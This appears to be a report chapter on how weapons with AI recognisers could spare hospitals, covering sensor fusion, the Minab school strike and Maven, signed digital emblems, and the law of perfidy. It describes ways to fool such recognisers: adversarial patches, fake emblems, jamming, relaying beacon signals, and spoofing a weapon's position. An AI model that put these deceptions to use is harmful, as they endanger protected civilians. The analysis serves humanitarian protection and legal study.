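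A designer can feed all the sensor data into one model, or let each sensor's software reach its own decision and then combine the decisions. Separate decisions are easier to analyse. In the earlier example of 1,000 attacks, 10 involve an unexpected protected object. The camera channel, meaning the camera and its software, catches 90% of these and wrongly vetoes 2% of the 990 lawful attacks. Suppose the weapon also has a radio channel that catches 80% and wrongly vetoes 1%. If the two fail independently, so that an error in one makes an error in the other no more likely, the rates are:

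- **Caught if either can veto:** 1 − (0.1 × 0.2) = 98%
- **Caught if both must agree:** 0.9 × 0.8 = 72%
- **Lawful attacks stopped if either can veto:** 1 − (0.98 × 0.99) = about 3%
- **Lawful attacks stopped if both must agree:** 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.02%

| Rule | Protected objects spared, out of 10 | Lawful attacks stopped, out of 990 | Share of vetoes that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera alone | 9 | about 20 | 31% |
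| Radio alone | 8 | about 10 | 45% |
| Either can veto | 9.8 | about 30 | 25% |
| Both must agree | 7.2 | about 0.2 | 97% |

When both channels report a protected object, they are almost certainly right. When only one does, it is right about 8% of the time.

### When both channels fail together

The 98% figure assumes that the camera and the radio channel miss objects independently. If the radio channel missed every object that the camera missed, the two together would catch only 90%, the same as the camera alone. If it missed 60% of those objects, they would catch 94%.

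Several safeguards can fail together. A clinic that moved into a cellar last night may have neither a painted cross nor a transmitter. A power cut can switch off both a hospital's transmitter and the lights on its roof emblem. Smoke can block both visible-light cameras and some infrared ones. Running two models on the same camera picture probably helps even less than adding a different sensor, because a patch designed for one detector sometimes fools another.

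Information from people has the same weakness. Devitt and colleagues describe a method called TIDY that groups sources, for example by organisation, nationality or location, on the assumption that sources in the same group will give similar reports. It also gives less weight to sources that have been unreliable before. Ten messages from one village then count for less than ten from unconnected people, which makes it harder for a group to get a false report accepted by repeating it.

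### Which rule suits which attacker

The next table applies the two rules to three simple attacks, on the assumption that a covered emblem is invisible to the camera and that jamming blocks the radio channel completely.

| Attack | Either can veto | Both must agree |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.8 spared, about 30 false vetoes | 7.2 spared, about 0.2 false vetoes |
| Enemy paints emblems on 100 lawful targets | 9.8 spared, about 117 false vetoes | 7.2 spared, about 1 false veto |
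| Someone covers the emblems on all 10 protected objects | 8 spared, about 30 false vetoes | None spared, about 0.2 false vetoes |
| Someone jams the radio channel everywhere | 9 spared, about 20 false vetoes | None spared, no false vetoes |

If either channel alone can veto a strike, a fighter can save a truck by faking one signal. Requiring both channels to agree on a veto instead lets someone who wants a hospital hit remove its protection by covering its markings with a sheet or jamming its signal. Jamming can also occur without hostile intent, because cities jam signals to keep out drones.

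If either channel can block an attack, anyone hiding a hospital has to defeat both. With one visible-light and one infrared camera, a single pattern would have to lower the higher of the two detection scores, and the same object would have to mislead one camera in reflected light and the other in heat. This is harder to design than an ordinary patch. But a sheet over the roof can hide the cross from both cameras without any special design, because the infrared camera may never have been able to make out the cross.

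### No-strike lists

A sheet does not change a building's coordinates. Galliott and Scholz suggest programming the locations of schools, hospitals and religious sites into weapons, which would protect even places that carry no emblem. The weapon would compare its aim point with the listed locations and block the attack if it was too close to one of them.

The size of the no-strike margin around a school is hard to choose when the school stands beside a barracks. A wide margin leaves room for errors in the coordinates or in the weapon's estimate of its own position, but it also shields part of the barracks. A list of locations also cannot keep up with ambulances, because they move, and an enemy could try to register an ammunition store as a clinic.

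Every list goes out of date. If 1% of military sites passed into civilian use each year, about 10 of the 1,000 sites on a target list would be wrong after one year, 49 after five and 96 after ten. A no-strike list leaves out hospitals and schools that opened after its last update.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026) reports at least 157 deaths, including 120 schoolchildren, though other counts differ. According to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), the Pentagon had not released its investigation by late November, although US officials had confirmed American involvement to several news outlets. A UN fact-finding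 mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States was responsible and that the strike was a war crime (Geo News, *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, 2026).

The evidence that old data caused the strike is strong. The school stood beside a Revolutionary Guard compound, but satellite pictures described by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) show that the site gained separate entrances by early 2016 and an outdoor play area by 2017. US Central Command used coordinates from a Defense Intelligence Agency database that still labelled the school as military, according to press reports summarised in Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026).

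An analyst had noticed the mistake and recorded the changes in 2019, but in a system with no connection to the main military intelligence database, according to 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese account of US reporting. Woodcock and Dorsey cite a former agency analyst who said that internal rules required a review of developed targets every three to five years, and that staff had repeatedly warned that records were going much longer without one. On a five-year cycle, two reviews would have been due between the new entrances and the strike.

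The role of AI is less clear. In March, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cited sources who blamed people, and an early internal finding also attributed the mistake to human error. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), from a partisan newsletter, summarises a September Bloomberg report that Pentagon investigators had listed overreliance on AI among the causes, along with flawed intelligence, old imagery and staff cuts.

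These accounts can both be right. The wrong label was years old, and according to the later reporting, some Central Command staff expected the Maven Smart System, a targeting platform made by the US company Palantir, to flag outdated or inconsistent records. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in the intelligence. So the reported failure was partly that people relied on a check nobody had agreed to provide.

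None of these accounts establishes that an AI model chose the school or labelled it a military site. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Anthropic's Claude model, working in Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, but this does not show that the school was one of them. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not create targets directly but helps identify points of interest. Völkerrechtsblog discusses Maven's part in the strike only as a possibility. Woodcock and Dorsey argue that AI turned old intelligence into strikes faster and left less time to check it. That is plausible, though the same database entry could have led to the strike at a slower pace.

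A recogniser that looked only for emblems would probably not have helped, since schools do not normally carry one. One trained on school buildings might have picked out the football pitch and painted walls visible in a 2018 satellite picture, if the missile's sensor could see them in time. A no-strike list would have helped only if it came from a different source, since one drawn from the same database would have repeated the error. The record itself was wrong at Minab, unlike at Kunduz, where the list was right but the crew could not easily consult it.

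More sensors do not fix this by themselves. Maven already combines radar signals, satellite and drone imagery and intercepted communications, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. The useful second source at Minab was Iranian business listings. Semafor notes that a search of them turned up the school. Erfan reports that Palantir has since added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target for anything that would disqualify it. The function would do most good if it also searched records kept outside the military.

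### Messages from protected sites

A hospital could also keep its own record up to date. Whiteflag, which Devitt and colleagues describe, is a free and open standard for messages such as protective signs, emergency signals and status reports. It uses a blockchain, a shared record copied across many computers, so that nobody can change an old entry without being noticed. A recipient can verify who sent a message, and a weapon could in principle receive one long before its camera could see the building. Authenticated beacons would send similarly verifiable signals from the site itself.

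PAUSE (Protected Assurance Understanding Situation and Entities) is a proposed network built around such messages. It would add satellite pictures, AI detections and reports from people in the area, and each organisation would decide how much to trust each source. Soldiers could announce their surrender by beacon or text message. An aid convoy could use the map to choose the road furthest from the fighting.

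Devitt and colleagues rate Whiteflag at level 5 on a nine-level scale of technical readiness, meaning it works in tests but needs more trials under operational conditions. PAUSE is still mostly a concept.

Authentication can show that a message came from a particular hospital's account, but not that the hospital has no rockets in its basement or that the sender acted freely. Devitt and colleagues mention a duress function for senders under coercion. An aid group that fears deliberate attack can encrypt its messages to hide them from a hostile army, but that army's weapons then cannot read them either. Aid organisations have also traditionally avoided sharing communication systems with armies, to stay neutral.

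The network needs communications, which war disrupts. If the connection fails, each copy of the ledger still records what its holder knew and when, and the copies update one another once the connection returns. Investigators could use this record to show that a commander had received a hospital's position. The later update doesn't help a weapon already in flight, which has to rely on the data it downloaded before launch. For a fixed hospital, an hour-old copy is far better than a ten-year-old one, but an ambulance driving at 60 kilometres an hour travels 10 kilometres in ten minutes.

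### Human confirmation

People can use information that the weapon's sensors can't pick up, such as a phone call from the hospital. They may also be better at identifying objects in images. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Maven's rate fell below 30% in bad conditions, such as poor visibility. Current models may do considerably better.

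Human review is most useful when the channels disagree. In the example with no attacker, exactly one channel reports a protected object in about 32 of the 1,000 attacks, and only two or three of those reports are right. Suppose the weapon vetoes an attack when both channels report a protected object and refers the case to a person when only one does. If the reviewer decides correctly 90% of the time, the combined system spares about 9.5 of the 10 protected objects and stops only about 3 lawful attacks. It protects nearly as many objects as letting either channel veto, with a tenth of the false vetoes.

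An enemy can overload this arrangement. Painting emblems on 100 lawful targets would raise the number of cases for review from about 32 to about 118. The reviewer would probably judge fewer than 90% of the painted ones correctly, because a well-painted red cross looks as genuine to a person as it does to the software.

Time is the other constraint. At Kunduz, about 19 minutes passed between the first calls from MSF staff and the end of the attack. A drone flying at 20 metres a second covers nearly 23 kilometres in that time. A dedicated reviewer who already had the picture on screen would be much faster, but the weapon would still have to be able to circle or turn away.

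Checking every target before launch avoids that problem, but takes many people. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that the United States struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war with Maven's help. Checking each for ten minutes would take seven people at any one time, around the clock. Woodcock and Dorsey report an ambition to generate up to 1,000 targets an hour, and the same check would then take 167 people at any one time. But according to Erfan's summary, US Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and no official responsible for civilian harm reviewed the Minab site before the strike.

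Reviewers also need evidence independent of the database entry that produced the target, because someone who sees only that entry will tend to approve it. Völkerrechtsblog warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine over one's own judgement or another expert's. The Australian cadets in the earlier experiment showed no such tendency, but they could see the person, which reviewers working through a target list often cannot do.

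If an enemy jams the link, the weapon has to decide the disputed cases alone. If it stops in all of them, either channel can veto an attack, and there are about 30 false vetoes. If it carries on, a veto requires both channels to agree, which spares only 7.2 of the 10. An enemy who learns which rule the weapon follows will know whether jamming helps.

### Learning from logged vetoes

Galliott and Scholz argue that a fake emblem may expose the person who used it, and their weapon's logs would help with this. A useful log would record the time, position, picture and each channel's result, so planners would know which sites to check with the Red Cross and against older surveillance pictures. They could then mark any false emblem as expected.

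Planners can also use logs to detect a campaign of deception. The camera alone would normally produce about 29 vetoes in 1,000 attacks, and the number would rarely exceed 40 by chance. If emblems were painted on 100 lawful targets, it would produce about 117. Most of the extra vetoes would come with no radio message, so planners would have reason to look at those sites first.

These checks could endanger real clinics. A makeshift clinic, like a fake one, may be missing from the Red Cross's records and may have put up its emblem only that week. Planners who treated those two facts as proof of a fake would leave the clinic unprotected against every later attack.

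The log also has to survive. A missile that destroys itself after a veto must transmit its log first, and jamming may prevent this. An army that wanted the recogniser to fail could delete or alter logs, though storing a digital fingerprint of each one on a shared ledger would expose later changes.

Larry Lewis, a co-author of the PAUSE proposal and a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is whether "anyone checks the answer afterwards". For that check, the weapon would have to record every attack, including those in which it detected no protected object, because a log of vetoes alone would omit any hospital the recogniser missed. Someone would then have to compare the records with what was on the ground.

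## Can the protective marking be made harder to hide or forge?

A painted red cross is easy to cover and easy to copy, and better detectors do not change that. Several groups have therefore proposed changing the marking. A hospital could make its emblem easier for sensors to detect, which would make it harder to hide, or add a signal that only a genuine hospital can produce, which would make it harder to forge. The ICRC's project is the furthest along, but it marks computer systems, so a missile would have nothing to detect.

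### Marks that more sensors can detect

*A next-generation protective emblem* includes a photograph of two British armoured vehicles of the same type, one used by engineers and the other by medics. They are hard to tell apart except by the small emblems on the medical vehicle, and a low-resolution or infrared sensor could easily miss those emblems.

According to the same article, the law already allows medical units to use light signals, radio signals, radar beacons and emblems that show up in infrared, as well as painted emblems.

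An infrared camera may not pick out a painted cross. A cross made of a material that emits or reflects more or less heat than its background would show up on the camera at night without a power supply, though the contrast would vary with the weather. Someone could still cover the cross with a sheet, and an enemy could still copy it.

The article also proposes a much larger emblem, which medics would form by arranging a field hospital's tents or containers in a cross of fixed dimensions. Some missiles navigate by measuring the height of the ground below them and comparing it with a stored map, and these could recognise the shape. A clinic in an ordinary building could not use this method, and an army could forge the emblem by arranging ammunition containers in the same shape.

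### Objects that models recognise easily

The mathematics behind adversarial patches can also work in a hospital's favour. Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Unadversarial Examples*, designed patterns that help a model to label an object correctly. They looked for the pattern *p* that makes the model's average error as small as possible:

**average over pictures *x* and placements *T* of *L*(*f*(*x* with *p* placed by *T*), *y*)**

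As in the formula for adversarial training, *f* is the model, *L* its error and *y* the correct label. *T* is a random position, size and angle, so the pattern has to help in many views.

In digital tests, a pattern covering 5% of the picture raised accuracy by an average of 31.7 percentage points across 15 kinds of simulated image damage, none of which the researchers had used to design the pattern. They then printed patterns, taped them to four objects and photographed each object from many angles with a phone.

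| Object | Correct labels without the pattern | Correct labels with the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Toy racing car | 22% | 83% |
| Eggnog container | 22% | 44% |
| Coffee pot | 39% | 56% |
| Toy plane | 67% | 83% |

All eight percentages are consistent with counts out of 18 photographs, so the gains are probably rough estimates. They also come from a classifier identifying household objects at close range, a very different task from detecting an ambulance from a drone.

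Salman and colleagues had full access to the model whose recognition they were trying to improve. But a hospital would not know which model an approaching weapon used, and might face weapons from several armies. *Defensive Patches for Robust Recognition in the Physical World* (2022) reports that patterns designed using several models at once worked better on unfamiliar models. In digital tests across four models, the average improvements were 20.18% against adversarial attacks and 31.10% against image damage.

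These patterns could also make forgery easier. A pattern that pushes a model towards "ambulance" on a real ambulance would probably do the same on an ammunition truck. Salman and colleagues did not test this, but their method is nearly the same as the one attackers use to make a model output a chosen label. If every ambulance carried the pattern, a fighter could photograph and print it. The pattern would reduce missed protections but probably increase false vetoes.

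### The cross-frequency emblem

Hinck and colleagues proposed an emblem that works across several kinds of sensor at once. *A next-generation protective emblem* (2024), the fuller version of the proposal, gives approximate ranges for each channel. The table adds the time a missile flying at 200 metres a second would take to cover each range.

| Channel | Approximate range | Time left | Main weaknesses |
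|---|---|---|---|
| Radar beacon | 1 to 100 km | 5 seconds to about 8 minutes | Buildings and bad weather |
| Radio tag | Metres to kilometres | At most 5 seconds per kilometre | Walls and other radio signals |
| Visible-light camera | Kilometres | 5 seconds per kilometre | Night and bad weather |
| Thermal camera | Kilometres | 5 seconds per kilometre | Low resolution and other heat sources |
| Sign or symbol | About 100 m | Half a second | Confusion with other shapes |

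A camera may detect a building from kilometres away but read a sign on it only from about 100 metres. A large roof emblem should be readable from farther away, but a beacon would still give a weapon much more time to turn away.

Real ranges depend on the transmitter's power, the antenna and the weather. The Earth's curvature also limits the range of a beacon on the ground. A drone flying at 100 metres loses line of sight to an antenna 10 metres up at a little over 50 kilometres.

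The 2024 article adds a secure code to the database check described earlier. The beacon's signal carries the code, and the database must confirm that it is authentic. The check fails if the weapon cannot reach the database. A digital signature avoids this problem because the weapon can verify it without contacting the database.

### How a beacon could prove its identity

A digital signature uses two linked numbers called keys. The hospital keeps the private key secret and uses it to calculate a signature for each message. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but cannot use the public key to produce one. An exchange could work like this:

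1. An authority that both sides trust inspects Hospital 12 and records its public key. The attacking force loads the key into its weapons before launch.
2. The hospital's beacon transmits "Hospital 12, position A, 14:05:10", followed by a signature calculated from exactly those words.
3. The weapon finds the stored key for Hospital 12 and checks the signature. If anyone has changed a single digit of the message, the check fails.
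4. The weapon compares the time with its own clock and rejects any message more than 10 seconds old.
5. The weapon checks whether position A is within the no-strike margin around its aim point. If it is, the weapon vetoes the attack.

Suppose that an enemy wants to protect an ammunition depot at position B, 5 kilometres from the hospital, or that someone wants the hospital hit.

| Trick | What happens |
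|---|---|
| Invent a hospital, or change the position in a real message | The signature check fails |
| Record a real message and play it back the next day | The time check fails |
| Retransmit a real message from the depot immediately | No veto, because the message still names position A |
| Give the weapon a false idea of its own position | May cause a false veto or a missed protection |
| Jam the hospital's beacon | The weapon receives no message, so the signal cannot protect the hospital |
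| Get hospital staff to sign a message naming position B | Causes a false veto, unless the key is valid only for position A |

The signature therefore stops the two easiest forgeries, which are copying the signal and claiming a false location. It does not prevent jamming, and a genuine key holder can still misuse it.

An ambulance is harder to authenticate than a building because it moves. Its beacon would have to find its position and sign a new message every few seconds. At 60 kilometres an hour, an ambulance moves about 170 metres in the 10 seconds that a message stays valid, so the no-strike margin would have to allow for that. If jamming blocked satellite navigation, the beacon might have no reliable position to sign.

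The signature leaves the message readable by anyone. The 2024 article points out that this matters for hospital ships, which must communicate without encryption.

According to the same article, misuse of a digital emblem is harder to document than misuse of a painted one, because nobody can photograph it. A drone might spare a depot without its operator ever knowing why. But a signed message, if recorded, is evidence of which key someone used to claim protection for the depot, whereas anyone could have painted a cross on it. The key's owner could still say it was stolen.

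### Relays and silent checks

The cross-frequency design ends with a radio query to a tag at the site. If the tag's reply gives an identity but no position, an enemy can put a device at a depot that relays the weapon's query to the real tag at a hospital and sends back its answer. Including a new random number in each query would stop the enemy from using an old recording, but the relay would still work because the real tag answers each new query.

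The weapon could detect the relay by timing the reply, a method called distance-bounding. A relay to a hospital 5 kilometres away adds 10 kilometres to the round trip, which takes radio waves about 33 microseconds. The tag's own delay would have to vary very little, which could be difficult to achieve in a cheap tag.

In *Oblivious Digital Tokens*, Liskij, Ding and colleagues (2025) reject distance-bounding for emblems on computer networks because the checker would have to be physically close to the device and the device would have to cooperate. Both objections are weaker for a missile, because it flies towards the site and queries a tag designed to reply.

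A different objection does apply to missiles, because a query warns the target. The 2024 article treats the warning as a benefit, because people could evacuate the building. But soldiers could evacuate too, and an enemy could tag its depots and use the tags as missile alarms. A draft by engineers at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet, takes the opposite view on emblems for computer systems. In this draft, *Digital Emblems*, Fainchtein, Linker and colleagues (2026) warn that an emblem could serve as an intrusion alarm if checks for it were detectable. They therefore require undetectable checks for law-of-war emblems, since armed forces are unlikely to look for an emblem if doing so gives away an attack.

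A weapon that only received signals would not reveal its presence, but it could not send a random number or time a reply. That may not matter much for a fixed hospital, because a signed broadcast of the hospital's position already defeats a relay. A short-range tag on an ambulance is harder to secure, because an enemy can relay the tag's signal if it broadcasts only an identity, and the weapon reveals itself if it has to query the tag first.

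### Fitting a signature into the signal

The data for these checks also has to fit into whatever the hospital can transmit. Websites prove their identity with an X.509 certificate, a file in which an authority vouches for a public key. According to *A next-generation protective emblem*, such a certificate usually takes 1 to 2 kilobytes, while a QR code holds 2 kilobytes and a passive radio tag, which has no battery, holds 1 kilobyte. A 2-kilobyte certificate would fill the QR code and be too big for the tag, leaving no room on either for the hospital's own message.

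In the exchange above, the weapon already stores the hospital's key, so the beacon does not need to send a certificate. It sends a short message and a signature, and the signature is 64 bytes long in common elliptic-curve systems. But the weapon cannot recognise a hospital that registered after the weapon's last update. If the beacon also sends the certificate, the weapon needs to store only the authority's key and can verify newly registered hospitals.

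Signatures designed to resist quantum computers are much larger. The US standards institute NIST published one such system, ML-DSA, in 2024. In its smallest version, a signature takes 2,420 bytes and a public key 1,312. A beacon that sent its key, the authority's signature on that key and its own signature on the message would need:

**1,312 + 2,420 + 2,420 = 6,152 bytes**

A radar link with a high data rate could send this data quickly. A slow long-range radio link carrying 1,000 bits a second would take about 49 seconds, during which a missile travelling at 200 metres a second would fly almost 10 kilometres. The slow link could send a 64-byte signature in about half a second. Storing the keys in the weapon would save time, but sending ML-DSA's signature on the message would still take more than 19 seconds.

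### Who vouches for the keys?

The 2024 article favours a central, neutral authority and suggests the ICRC because it already has that role for the traditional emblem. The authority would sign each hospital's certificate and could revoke it after misuse.

The alternative is a blockchain, as in the Whiteflag standard described earlier, where participants check one another's entries in a shared record. The article objects that warring parties would still have to agree on who deserves an emblem, and that writing the rules into software only makes the disagreement harder to settle. In many blockchains, the participants with the most computing power or digital currency have the most influence over which entries are accepted, which would be a bad way to decide whether a poor country's clinic is genuine.

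Fainchtein and colleagues reject a central authority too. Their draft says the law of war leaves authorisation to states and other competent parties, so no central body may control who uses the emblem.

The Authentic Digital Emblem (ADEM), which the ICRC chose for computer systems, has many authorities instead of one. Under the *ADEM Core Specification* (Linker, 2026), a hospital signs its own emblem, and other organisations sign endorsements of the hospital's key. States or aid organisations can act as authorities, and whoever checks the emblem decides which ones to trust. An army might distrust an endorsement from the enemy's health ministry but accept one from a neutral state.

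This avoids a single point of control, but it lets the attacker decide which authorities to trust. An army could refuse to trust any authority that endorsed its enemy's hospitals, and its weapons would then ignore valid signatures.

Linker also allows an endorsement to limit what the hospital's key may mark and how long each emblem lasts. ADEM applies these limits to network addresses, but a version for buildings could limit Hospital 12's key to position A. Hospital staff could then not sign for the depot, even if they wanted to. To shield its ammunition with the hospital's emblem, the enemy would have to move it to the hospital, which no signature can prevent. An ambulance moves, so its key could not be limited to one position, though an authority might restrict it to one district.

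### Cancelling a key when the weapon is offline

Suppose soldiers steal Hospital 12's private key on Monday and the authority revokes it on Tuesday. A weapon with a connection can look up the revocation, but one without a connection has only the data its owner loaded before launch, so it may still accept the key on Wednesday.

A weapon can carry a list of revoked keys, which helps if the force updates the list before every launch. ADEM's specification does not prescribe a method, but it recommends the offline lists that browser makers such as Mozilla already produce for website certificates. These would work for a missile that flies for twenty minutes, but less well for munitions that leave the depot with an old list.

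The other approach is to make each emblem expire. ADEM requires every emblem to have a start and expiry time, and the example in the specification lasts about 31 days. A thief who copied that emblem could reuse it until it expired, and one who stole the private key could keep signing new emblems until the hospital's endorsement expired. Limiting both emblems and endorsements to one day would reduce the damage, but the hospital would need a new endorsement every day. A besieged hospital that lost its connection for two days would be left without a valid emblem, probably when it most needed protection.

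The designer could reduce this problem by having the weapon refer a recently expired emblem to a person when it can. For cases when it can't, the designer has to choose between having the weapon accept an emblem whose key may be stolen and having it ignore the emblem of a hospital that may be cut off.

The 2024 article also suggests that an authority could revoke every emblem an offending party uses. This might deter cheating, but it would also punish that party's real hospitals and their innocent patients.

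### Digital emblems for computer systems

In 2020 the ICRC began work on a digital emblem to show hackers working for armed forces that a server or network belongs to a hospital or aid organisation. According to its *Modern Warfare; Timeless Emblems*, the ICRC chose ADEM after almost four years of consultation with states, Red Cross and Red Crescent organisations and experts. An international Red Cross conference encouraged further work in 2024.

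The second phase of the Digital Emblem Project began in Geneva on 9 July 2026, according to the Order of Malta's *Global Launch of the Digital Emblem Project, Phase II* (2026). Seydtaghia's *ICRC launches a digital emblem* reports that the ICRC described this phase as operational, and that it is uncertain whether armies or other hackers will respect the emblem. Mitchell's *Microsoft backs Red Cross digital emblem initiative* (2026) reports that Microsoft is supporting the work. The ICRC is still discussing with states how to bring the emblem into the law of war.

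The IETF's working group on digital emblems is at an earlier stage. Its charter, on the IETF's *Digital Emblems (diem)* page, requires it to finish a list of requirements, then an overall design, then a protocol. The charter scheduled the final round of comments on the requirements for November 2025, but slides from the IETF (2026) show that this round was still under way at the group's meeting on 23 July 2026, and that the chairs wanted to move on to the design. ADEM's specification was one of several related drafts that the group had not adopted, according to the IETF's list of documents that month.

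Neither project yet covers hospital buildings. ADEM identifies what it protects by domain name or internet address. The working group's definition of an asset includes physical places and things, but its first protocol will find emblems through the Domain Name System, the internet's directory of names, and a missile has no obvious way to find the domain name of the building ahead of it. The group's charter also excludes QR codes, Bluetooth and the short-range radio chips in bank cards.

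| Project | What it marks | How a checker finds the mark | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-frequency emblem | Buildings, vehicles and people | Radar, radio tags and cameras | Research proposal |
| ICRC digital emblem, using ADEM | Computer systems | Internet messages and the Domain Name System | Operational phase since July 2026 |
| IETF working group | Anything with a domain name, at first | The Domain Name System | Still settling requirements in July 2026 |

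The working group's plans could eventually become more useful for weapons. Fainchtein and colleagues say the general design must not assume internet access. They also describe an emblem on a radio chip that would mark whatever the chip was attached to, but they leave this to future work. Their draft also covers marking physical objects, such as civil aircraft and diplomatic pouches.

A mark on a computer can also protect the wrong machine. Liskij and colleagues describe how a dishonest administrator could give a hospital's internet address to a military computer, or route military traffic through a hospital's machine. In both cases, the signature is genuine but the checker links it to the wrong device, as with a relayed radio tag.

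One proposal would give each protected device a secure chip area that adds a proof to every encrypted connection the device starts. The proof takes about 144 milliseconds per connection. After breaking into a device, an attacker would use the proof to confirm that the program it planted and the emblem are on the same machine. This check suits hacking, where the attacker can look around before doing damage, but not missile strikes, because a missile cannot inspect a hospital from inside before hitting it.

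### Why a hospital might not want a beacon

A beacon that a missile can detect from 100 kilometres away also reveals the hospital's location to everyone else. This may matter little for a large hospital that is already on every map, but it could be fatal for a field unit near the front, particularly against an army that attacks medics on purpose. The 2024 article recommends that mobile units use visual emblems or short-range transmitters instead, though this loses most of the extra warning time. SecurityWeek reported similar concerns that the ICRC's digital emblem project could give attackers a list of "soft targets".

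Fainchtein and colleagues respond that organisations must be able to remove an emblem whenever the risk outweighs the benefit. In the July version of their draft, they set a stricter requirement that nobody should be able to tell after removal that the emblem ever existed. This is hard to reconcile with a blockchain, which keeps every entry permanently, and hard to guarantee for a radio beacon, because an enemy may have recorded its signals.

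Removal also makes it harder to hold an attacker to account. After a strike, investigators would want to know whether the emblem was available and whether the attacker received and checked it. The hospital could keep evidence that the emblem was available, but if checks are undetectable, only the attacker can have evidence of whether it received and checked the emblem. Investigators would again depend on the weapon's own logs.

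Many protected sites may never have a beacon, because it costs money, needs power and maintenance, and has to survive the fighting. Fainchtein and colleagues report that most international medical charities already use their own logos instead of the red cross or red crescent, even where they could get permission to use one of those emblems. In the earlier example, the radio channel caught 80% of protected objects. If only half of all protected objects had a working transmitter, the channel would catch 40% overall at the same rate. The greater danger is that soldiers would come to treat a missing signal as a sign that a building was not protected.

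The 2024 article calls for all new weapons to carry the necessary sensors, and for armies to refit old weapons or take them out of service. According to the article, some manufacturers and governments would probably not comply, and a state could program its weapons to ignore the signal.

Just Security welcomes the search for a new emblem but finds that existing proposals place "high technical hurdles" in the way of widespread use. Its proposed tests of current emblems would require nothing new from clinics and could begin while engineers are still working on the beacons.

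## What does the law say about deceiving or disabling a recogniser?

The law of war allows an army to deceive enemy machines in most of the ways described so far. It forbids a false red cross, but lawyers disagree about a pattern that only software would recognise as one. The main rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States and Israel have not joined it, though lawyers generally regard its ban on perfidy as customary law that binds every state.

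### Perfidy, ruses and misuse of emblems

Article 37 of the Protocol prohibits killing, injuring or capturing an adversary by perfidy, which means leading an adversary to believe that the law of war protects someone, while intending to betray that belief. A soldier breaks this rule by raising a white flag and then shooting the enemy who comes to accept the surrender.

Deception alone does not break Article 37. In *Perfidy in Cyberspace*, Price (2020), a US Marine Corps lawyer, gives the example of a unit that sends a few soldiers out under a flag of truce only to delay the enemy. This fits the definition of perfidy but does not break Article 37, because it harms nobody. It does break a separate rule against misusing the flag.

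Article 37 also permits ruses of war, which mislead the enemy without abusing legal protection or breaking any other rule. Its examples are camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation.

Article 38 prohibits improper use of the red cross and other recognised emblems, whether or not anyone is hurt. It also covers the protective signals that the Geneva Conventions and the Protocol establish, such as certain radio signals for medical transport. A new digital emblem would not automatically have the same protection.

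### Four cases

| Case | Perfidy? | Misuse of an emblem? |
|---|---|---|
| A tank painted to confuse a detector | No, this is camouflage | No |
| A tank bearing a false red cross | Yes, if the crew uses the deception to kill, injure or capture | Yes, always |
| A tank with a pattern that only a machine reads as a red cross | Disputed, and only if the deception leads to death, injury or capture | Probably not under the current rule |
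| A hospital whose emblem someone secretly obscures | No, because nobody is faking protection | Probably not, but it may count as an attack on the hospital |

The painted tank is the easiest case. Kwik points out that a manual on air and missile warfare lists false electronic, optical or acoustic signals as lawful ruses, and that description seems to cover most adversarial examples.

But the crew may not know why the paint works. In the Lieber Institute's *Anti-AI Countermeasures in Warfare* (2024), Kwik imagines soldiers whose sunglasses make an autonomous tank classify them as Red Cross staff. The soldiers can see that the tank doesn't fire on them, but not how it has classified them. Perfidy requires intent, so an accidental "Red Cross" label should not count as perfidy. An army that discovered the label and kept issuing the sunglasses would be harder to excuse.

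The crew of the tank with a false red cross breaks Article 38 as soon as it displays the emblem, even if the tank never fires. This applies whether a pilot or a recogniser detects the cross. Kwik notes that if the crew then uses the deception to kill someone, it commits a war crime.

### Can a machine be deceived in the legal sense?

A pattern that only a machine recognises as a red cross is harder to classify, because Article 37 refers to an adversary's "confidence" and belief. The best-known discussion of this is in the Tallinn Manual 2.0, an influential but unofficial study of how international law applies to cyber operations. Its experts considered malware that an enemy's pacemaker accepts as a genuine update from a civilian manufacturer, and that later kills the wearer. Most thought this would be perfidy. A minority disagreed because they thought confidence requires a human being.

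Price defends the minority view, mainly from the wording of the law. Price argues that people can be killed, injured or captured, whereas a computer is at most an object, with no beliefs, that does what its program specifies. The International Criminal Court's definition of the crime and the US law on military commissions both refer to the confidence or belief of "one or more persons".

Price also thinks the law should stay this way. An army may lawfully use enemy passwords, because the law expects each side to guard its own. Price would likewise expect armed forces to protect their computer systems.

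The Lieber Institute's *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2026), by Samuel White, Jonathan Kwik and Dora Velenczei, takes the opposite view. It describes a convoy of unmanned vehicles that transmits humanitarian codes and moves like a medical evacuation. The enemy's software classifies the convoy as medical and withholds fire. The convoy then launches drones that kill the defenders.

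White, Kwik and Velenczei argue that software which holds fire because a signal indicates legal protection has relied on that signal as a soldier would, even though it believes nothing. They say Article 37 exists to keep such signals reliable, so it should not matter whether a person or a machine receives them. If the article covered only signals received by people, weapons that respected protected status more faithfully would be easier to exploit, and armies would have a reason to make them less careful.

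This is a change of position for Kwik, who wrote in March 2024 that machines "cannot be fooled into anything" and preferred the reading that requires a human. The idea that deceiving a machine can be perfidy is much older. *Internet Attacks*, a 2001 policy paper, followed a 1999 work by Sharp in treating it as perfidy to make enemy information systems identify US military targets as neutral.

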